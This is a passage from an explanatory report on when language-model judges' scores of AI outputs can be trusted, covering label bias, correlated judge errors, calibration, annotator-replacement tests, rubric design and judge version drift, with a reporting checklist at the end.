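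Morabito and colleagues' experiment shows that a description of a model can affect users' ratings even after they have used it. It doesn't establish their stronger conclusion that the ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model. Users rated their general impression of a model, while the rubric applied to single pieces of work. Their conversations also differed. On the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, and those who expected a weak one collaborated more, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect different experiences with the model. Isolating bias in scoring would require people to score identical outputs under different descriptions.

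*Know Your Author* (2026) came closer to that design. It presented short stories as written by a person, as written by an AI, or with no label. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. But with about 250 readers, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point.

### The wording of the question

A small pilot from 2026 suggests that the way a question is put affects models more than people. A machinist ran it by hand and posted the results on a forum. Grok, ChatGPT and Claude read two conversations and assessed the person in them, so the pilot is about judging people and not AI systems. Each model received ten versions of the request, some flattering, some neutral and some critical. Two people answered the same ten. The machinist then calculated how much of the spread in each evaluator's scores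 the wording explained:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between types of wording}}{\text{total variation}}$$

The result was 71 to 95 per cent for the models, and 33 and 56 per cent for the two people.

The contrast is weak evidence. The models answered each request in a fresh session, whereas a person remembers earlier answers and may try to be consistent. With so few scores, chance also inflates the measure. If ten random scores fall into three groups, it averages 2/9, or 22 per cent. Some of the requests also differed in substance. Grok gave one conversation 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade it like a teacher and 4 when asked to be as critical as possible, and at least part of that drop comes from following the instruction.

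*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) instead found people more sensitive than language models. Rewording a set of scenarios moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and those of four models by 0.42 to 1.25. The rewording changed the scenarios' meaning, so a large shift may have been the right response. This study also did not involve scoring an AI system.

### The same information for people and models

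None of these experiments shows whether what evaluators are told changes people's and models' scores by the same amount when they score the same AI system. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) comes closest. It gave 556 people and 13 models pairs of passages in a particular style, such as science fiction or Cockney dialect. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was an English translation of the French author Raymond Queneau. Evaluators saw the passages with no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels, and chose the one that matched the style better.

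| Share that chose GPT-4's passage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the author labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. People and models differed by about 6 points without labels and by 18 with correct labels. A developer who compared the two groups with the labels visible would have found a disagreement about GPT-4's writing that came largely from the labels.

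All 13 models, many of them now old, reacted to the labels more strongly than people did on average. The models also showed the effect with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. In one task, the passage had to avoid the letter "e", a rule anyone could check, and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's passage in 11 of 38 cases when the labels were correct, but in 23 of 36 when it carried the human label. People chose it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 when the labels were correct.

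Haverals and Martin asked for a choice between two passages, however, and not for scores on a rubric, and half of the material was a person's work. A short search turned up no study that gives people and several models the same extra information while they score one AI system with a shared rubric. That comparison appears to be missing. It would need four sets of scores for the same outputs, from people and from each model, with and without the information. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the people's average scores without and with it, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ are a model's, then the difference between their reactions is

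$$(M_1 - M_0) - (P_1 - P_0)$$

Suppose the lease lowers people's average score for the assistant from 3.8 to 3.0 and a model's from 4.2 to 3.9. The model's shift minus people's is −0.3 − (−0.8) = 0.5, so by people's standard the model gave the lease too little weight. Information that should not matter, such as the law firm's name, should shift neither score, so people's shift is not the standard there. If the name shifted a model's score exactly as much as people's, the model would agree with them perfectly about its effect and would share their bias.

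## Deciding when a language model's scores can be used

Whether a developer can rely on an LLM judge depends on how the scores will be used, because each use needs a different kind of agreement with human evaluators.

### Four uses of a score

| Use | What must match people's scores | What does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking several systems | The order of the systems' averages | Leniency that is equal for all systems |
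| Applying a fixed pass mark | The scores themselves, above all near the mark | Errors far from the mark |
| Tracking one system over time | The size and direction of changes | Leniency that stays constant |
| Finding faults | Verdicts on single outputs and criteria | A composite that is slightly off |

Suppose experts and two LLM judges score four versions of the lease assistant, and the developer will release any version with a composite score of at least 4. In this invented example, both judges' scores average 0.6 points higher than the experts', but only one judge's scores are 0.6 points higher for every version.

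| Version | Experts | Evenly lenient judge | Unevenly lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| C | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| D | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The evenly lenient judge ranks the versions exactly as the experts do, but it passes B, C and D where the experts pass only D. If its pass mark is raised to 4.6, it also passes only D. The same change would not fix the other judge, which would still pass B and also ranks B above C. Leniency of this size is realistic. In the Japanese counselling study, the four models' composite scores for one counsellor were 0.3 to 1.2 points above the experts'.

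Uneven leniency also makes a judge's scores unreliable for tracking changes between versions. If the developer replaced version B with version C, the experts' composite score would rise by 0.3 points, but the unevenly lenient judge's would fall by 0.4.

Finding faults is the most demanding use, because errors on single replies no longer cancel out. Suppose experts find that 10 of 100 replies lack a necessary warning. An LLM judge also flags 10 replies, but only 6 of them are among the experts' 10. The pass rate for caution is 90 per cent in both cases, although the judge missed four faults and raised four false alarms.

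### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging several judges reduces error, but by less than the number of judges suggests. Suppose each judge's score is the score the output deserves plus an error. The errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average of $k$ errors comes from $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

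$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If the errors were independent, $m$ judges would have an average error with variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Five judges whose errors have a correlation $r$ of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this equivalent number above $1/r$.

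| Judges | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.4$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The correlation $r$ in this formula is between the judges' errors, not their scores. Two accurate judges have highly correlated scores simply because both follow the quality of the output. A developer therefore needs human scores, or some other standard, to estimate $r$.

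In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the most common answer among 100 people. People had written the sentences, so the study is only indirect evidence about scoring AI output. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The same formula gave 5.79 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

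The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On another set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. These comparisons somewhat favour the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires the human answers. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, since an answer that 45 of the 100 people chose counts as wrong if 50 chose another. But Kohli also found that the panel was equivalent to only about two judges on a task where models choose the better of two AI responses, so the problem is not confined to ambiguous sentences.

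The formula covers only the errors that vary from output to output. If the judges share a leniency of $b$ points, averaging leaves it untouched, and the average squared error is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If the judges share a leniency of 0.7 points, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.6, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 0.86 points for one judge, 0.81 for five and 0.80 for an unlimited number. If the judges on such a panel agreed closely, their average would look far more precise than it is.

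### More judges or more outputs

A score can also be unreliable because the system answered too few questions. Generalizability theory extends the intraclass correlation to handle several sources of variation at once. For systems that all answer the same prompts and have the same judges, the reliability of their ranking is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_{spj}^2}{n_p n_j}}$$

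Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems, $\sigma_{sp}^2$ reflects how much better some systems do on particular prompts, $\sigma_{sj}^2$ reflects judges' leanings towards particular systems, and $\sigma_{spj}^2$ is the remaining variance. There are $n_p$ prompts and $n_j$ judges. Suppose the four variances are 0.30, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.30. One judge with 5 prompts gives a reliability of 0.57. Five judges with 5 prompts give 0.68, but one judge with 25 prompts gives 0.78 from the same number of scores.

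*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) is an early application of generalizability theory to language-model scoring. Two trained people and seven models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 120 texts that 30 students had written for a Chinese exam, so the study is only an analogy for scoring an AI system. The people's scores were more reliable overall, though the models came closer on stories than on replies to emails. Combining human and model scores improved reliability. The models are now obsolete and there were only two human raters, but the method is still useful because it can show whether further work should go into more judges or more outputs. However, it measures consistency, so it would count a bias towards one system that all the judges share as a real difference between systems.

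### Putting judges on a common scale

When judges differ in leniency, a developer can standardise their scores before averaging them. Each judge's average is subtracted from that judge's scores, and the result is divided by the judge's standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Standardizing each judge's scores turns both Anna's 2, 3 and 4 for three systems and Ben's 3, 4 and 5 into −1, 0 and 1. It also stops judges who use more of the scale from dominating the average ranking.

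Standardised scores no longer have the rubric's meaning. A zero is the average of the systems being compared, so a pass mark of 4 has no equivalent. Standardising also stretches small differences. A judge's scores of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 become −1, 0 and 1, even if the differences are noise. It also can't correct for a judge that is more lenient towards some systems than others.

Standardising each judge's scores fails when only one system is scored, because each judge's only score is also that judge's average. Correlation fails for the same reason. Standardising over the system's separate replies doesn't help, because each judge's scores then average zero whether the system is excellent or terrible.

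A language-model judge's scores can be converted to the experts' scale using anchors, which are other outputs that the experts have already scored. Suppose the experts' scores for the anchors average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, while the judge's average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the judge gives a new output 4.4, half a standard deviation above its average, the matching point on the experts' scale is 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.9. That is too high as a prediction of the experts' score unless the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. With a correlation of 0.5, the best straight-line prediction is 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.7.

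### Learning to predict each person's ratings

This kind of correction is called calibration. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate version that uses all of a judge's answers to predict how a particular person would rate a conversation. It works in four steps.

1. The rubric has nine questions about a conversation with a computer-help assistant. One is about the user's overall satisfaction, and the others cover qualities such as conciseness and the use of sources.
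2. The language model answers each question separately. Instead of keeping only its answer, the method records the probability the model gives to every possible answer. If these are 10, 20, 50 and 20 per cent for scores of 1 to 4, the expected score is 2.8.
3. A small neural network takes in the probabilities for all nine questions and learns to predict the ratings that people gave. Some of its weights apply to everyone, and others are specific to one person, so it can learn that someone rarely gives a 4 or cares a lot about citations.
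4. For a new conversation, the network predicts the probability of each answer from each person. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results gives the predicted score.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 sets of ratings of artificial conversations, then tested it on 223 real conversations that the raters had held themselves. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. The table shows how well each method predicted satisfaction on the scale from 1 to 4. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

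| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the training average | 0.82 | None |
| Model's expected score for satisfaction | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Calibration using the satisfaction question alone | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, no personal weights | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| All nine questions, with personal weights | 0.422 | 0.350 |

Before calibration, the model's scores were worse than guessing the same number every time. The full method halved the error, and Hashemi and colleagues say it explains about three-quarters of the variation in people's ratings. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.35, which over one pooled set of ratings would leave at least 88 per cent of the variation unexplained. Both figures could be right if the correlations were calculated separately for each person and then averaged. In that case, most of the improvement comes from learning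 how high each person's ratings usually are, and much less from telling good conversations from bad ones.

The correlation rose to 0.717 when the network also received a person's own answers to the other eight questions. So the rubric covered much of what made people satisfied, and the weakness was in the model's answers. A stronger model might do much better. The method still needs ratings from the people whose scores it predicts, and Hashemi and colleagues did not test whether it can choose between systems of similar quality.

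Any calibration needs two separate sets of human scores, one to fit the correction and one to check it, because the correction may overfit the first set.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a language-model judge is good enough, which an agreement figure such as 0.6 does not settle. The test compares the judge with each human rater in turn and measures whose scores are closer to those of the remaining raters.

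Suppose three experts give a reply 3, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it 4. When the first expert is left out, the remaining scores are both 4. The judge matches them and the first expert is a point away, so the judge wins. When the second expert is left out, the remaining scores are 3 and 4. The judge and the second expert both gave 4, so they tie, which counts as a success for both. The same happens with the third expert.

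The test repeats this for every reply. For each expert, it computes $\rho^f$, the share of replies on which the judge was at least as close as the expert, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the expert was at least as close as the judge. The judge beats that expert if a statistical test supports

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than the human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained non-specialists and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple tests.

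The allowance means that a judge can be worse than the experts and still pass. Suppose an expert is strictly closer on 40 of 100 replies, the judge on 30, and they tie on 30. The average difference $\bar d = \rho^h - \rho^f$ is then 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.10-0.20}{0.835/\sqrt{100}} = -1.2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. This is not low enough to be significant. With the same proportions on 300 replies, $t$ is about −2.1, which is low enough. If the other experts' results were the same, the judge would pass although it lost to every one of them more often than it won. That may be a sensible bargain for a cheap first screening, but it is not evidence that the judge is as good as an expert.

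The test rests on several assumptions:

- The outputs are a random sample of those the judge will score later. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100, and at least 30 per rater.
- There are at least three raters. With two, each is the only standard for the other, and no group view exists.
- The raters' shared view is a good stand-in for the right score. Weak raters can make a judge look good, so a report should give the agreement between them.

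Passing is also weak evidence of agreement on criteria where nearly all outputs get the same mark. On the SummEval news summaries, human raters gave a 5 for factual consistency 89 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B, a weak model, passed on this criterion because it gave similarly high marks, even though its scores over all the criteria correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each criterion separately and offer a correction for lopsided marks. They also describe a version of the test that compares ranks instead of scores, which is better when the developer only needs a ranking.

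In many projects, each rater scores only a few outputs, which makes it difficult to compare a language-model judge with each rater. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares panels instead. It repeatedly draws a sample of outputs and three human scores for each, replaces one of the three at random with the judge's score, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if, with 95 per cent confidence, the swap raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than a tenth. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.6, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56.

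Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, only some of them of AI output. Judges passed in 35 per cent of the combinations with a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt. The figure rose to 47 per cent when a pass with any of up to five prompts counted, though trying more prompts also makes a lucky pass more likely. On photographs with known labels, 8 of the 9 set-ups at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 outputs were usually enough.

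The allowance in this test grows as people disagree more, so a judge that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

Both tests concern replacing one rater. A developer who replaces a whole panel with one judge loses the precision of averaging several people's scores, even if the judge is as good as any one of them. Both results also depend on who is on the panel, since a judge may agree well with experts but hardly at all with crowdworkers.

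### RAND's comparison of five methods

Developers often try to improve a judge by making the procedure more elaborate. At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods against expert scores:

- giving the judge the whole rubric in one call
- having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first
- checking a list of required items one at a time and adding up the results
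- breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria
- letting a program called DSPy search for a better prompt, using artificial examples

The material came from four benchmarks. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and TwistDNA has records of AI agents trying to order DNA. PERSUADE has 235 school essays and serves only as a comparison because students wrote them. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert scores as a percentage of the scale. The split-rubric column covers item lists for the two biology benchmarks and sub-criteria for the other two.

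| Benchmark | Whole rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten rubric | DSPy prompt | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 | Not tested |
| BioTAQ | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| TwistDNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 | Not tested |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 15.9 |

The plain rubric did best or nearly best everywhere, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. But some of the elaborate methods may have failed for technical reasons. Four of the five models had an error of 43.6 or 43.7 per cent on HarmBench with the rewritten rubric, and four of the five had an error of exactly 18.8 per cent on TwistDNA with DSPy. Different models are very unlikely to make errors of the same size unless the prompts led them to give nearly every output the same score. The results are a good reason to try the plain rubric first, but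 they are weaker evidence that rewriting or optimising a rubric is generally a bad idea.

Checking items separately helped the two smallest GPT models on BioTAQ, where some questions have as many as 22 required points. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 17.5 to 14.8 per cent, but differences of this size are uncertain with only 48 answers.

The non-experts were three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants for BioTAQ. After adjusting for differences between graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on the essays. On BioTAQ it was 1.5 points lower, which was not statistically significant. They estimate that the model cost less than a thousandth as much. Because each task had only three non-experts, the results are better evidence for using a model in place of untrained graders than for any exact ranking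 of their accuracy. They do not show that GPT-4.1 can replace the experts, because Dev and colleagues did not measure how far one expert's scores were from the others'.

### When the judge itself changes

All these checks apply to one judge model with one prompt. Suppose a developer has tracked the lease assistant for a year, and its composite score suddenly falls from 4.1 to 3.8. The assistant may have become worse, or the company behind the judge may have updated it. The developer can distinguish between these explanations by having the judge rescore the old anchor outputs. If their scores also fall by 0.3 points, the judge has changed, and if they stay the same, the assistant has probably changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) turns this idea into a statistical procedure for continuous checking. The procedure depends on the anchors' human scores still being right, so the developer needs to renew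 them when standards change.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) examined what happens when a newer version of a model replaces an older one as the judge. Each version scored the same research proposals with the same prompts. The proposals were based on conference submissions, so the study is a comparison for the scoring of AI output.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Rank agreement between versions (Kendall's tau) | Share of the top 30% that changed |
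|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Newer judges were therefore not generally stricter, contrary to a common assumption. The new version of Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, a more serious problem that its average does not show. It still wrote a different explanation for each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed only at turning its assessment into a score. The same version scored code reviews without this problem, so a judge that works on one kind of material may fail on another.

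Some of the turnover would have happened without a new version, because the judges' rankings also varied between reruns of the same version. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral beyond what reruns produced. Gemma had the largest increase, although its average barely changed.

Zhang and Yang propose that developers test a new judge before using it. The test takes about 200 calls and uses anchors, which include proposals known to be sound and others known to be flawed. The developer runs three checks in order.

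| Check | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell outputs apart? | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree on the ranking less than either agrees with itself on a rerun | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
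| Has only the level changed? | More than 10% of anchors move across the pass mark | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

Calibration can correct only a change in the overall level of scores. If the old judge gave two outputs the same score and the new judge gives them different scores, no formula applied to the old scores can reproduce the difference.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tried the rule on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new version was stricter, and 12.5 per cent of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so under the rule the scores needed calibration. This was correct, but the anchors understated the problem, because 33 per cent of the larger set of proposals crossed the mark. Calibration reduced the share of changed decisions to 19 per cent, which is still high.

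The rule is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Zhang and Yang treat Qwen as mainly a change of level, but on the full set of proposals its ranking also changed by more than reruns would explain, which calls for rescoring. The second and third checks measure how closely the new judge matches the old one, not how accurate it is. Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better than their predecessors did. Adjusting a better judge to match a worse one would keep old and new scores comparable but would preserve old mistakes. If the developer still has the old outputs, rescoring them is usually better.

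### The objection from validity

Every method so far uses human scores as the standard, directly or through anchors. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this assumes the human scores are valid. Agreement with human scores is evidence of convergent validity, which means that a new measure gives similar results to an established one. This agreement supports the new measure only if the established one is valid. Studies of text quality often leave their criteria undefined or give raters vague instructions, so the human scores may not measure the intended quality.

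The tests described above would also miss a mistake that experts and language-model judges share. If both prefer long, confident answers, the judge will agree well with the experts and may pass the alternative annotator test. Improving its agreement with them could strengthen the bias. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to people and models limits every test based on human ratings.

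The usual argument for treating human scores as the standard is that no better standard is available. Rubrics exist for work that has no answer key, so somebody has to decide whether a reply is clear or a counsellor understood the client. This argument is strong for qualities that are partly a matter of how people react. If tenants consistently find a reply confusing, it is not clear, whatever score a model gives it. The argument is much weaker for correctness, because three experts can all be wrong about a notice period, and the lease or the law can show that they are.

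Human scores are a necessary check on a language model's scores for some criteria, but other checks can replace them for the rest. Where facts can settle a criterion, a developer should check the model's scores against the facts. For other criteria, some tests don't depend on matching a human score for each output. A developer can remove a warning from a good reply and see whether the caution score falls, or add empty praise and see whether any score rises. Later outcomes can also help, such as whether tenants who followed highly rated advice kept their deposits. These checks don't justify skipping the human comparison. If a model disagrees with competent people about clarity and no other evidence supports its scores, a developer has no grounds for trusting them.

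### What a report of scores should state

A published composite of 4.1 means little without the following information:

- what decision the scores are for, and any pass mark
- the full rubric, the formula for the composite, and the scores on each criterion
- the exact version of the model, its prompt and settings, the date, and everything the judge saw besides the output
- how many outputs and runs the score is based on, how the developer chose the outputs, and how much the score changed on a rerun
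- who the human raters were, how many there were, what training and information they had, and how well they agreed with each other
- agreement between the judge and people on each criterion, with the name and version of the statistic and its uncertainty
- the judge's leniency in points, separately for each system if there are several
- for a panel, each judge's scores as well as the average, and the correlation between their errors if human scores allow an estimate
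- any calibration or replacement test, including the allowance $\varepsilon$, the outputs used to fit and to check it, and any prompts or judges that the developer tried and dropped

For the lease assistant, the central part might read: "Three tenancy lawyers and a language-model judge scored the same 100 replies. The lawyers' composite score was 3.6 and the model's was 4.1. The lawyers failed 10 replies on caution. The model failed 6 of those, plus 4 that the lawyers had passed." A developer could see from this that the model's 4.1 does not justify release when the pass mark is 4, and that a person still has to check the replies for missing warnings.
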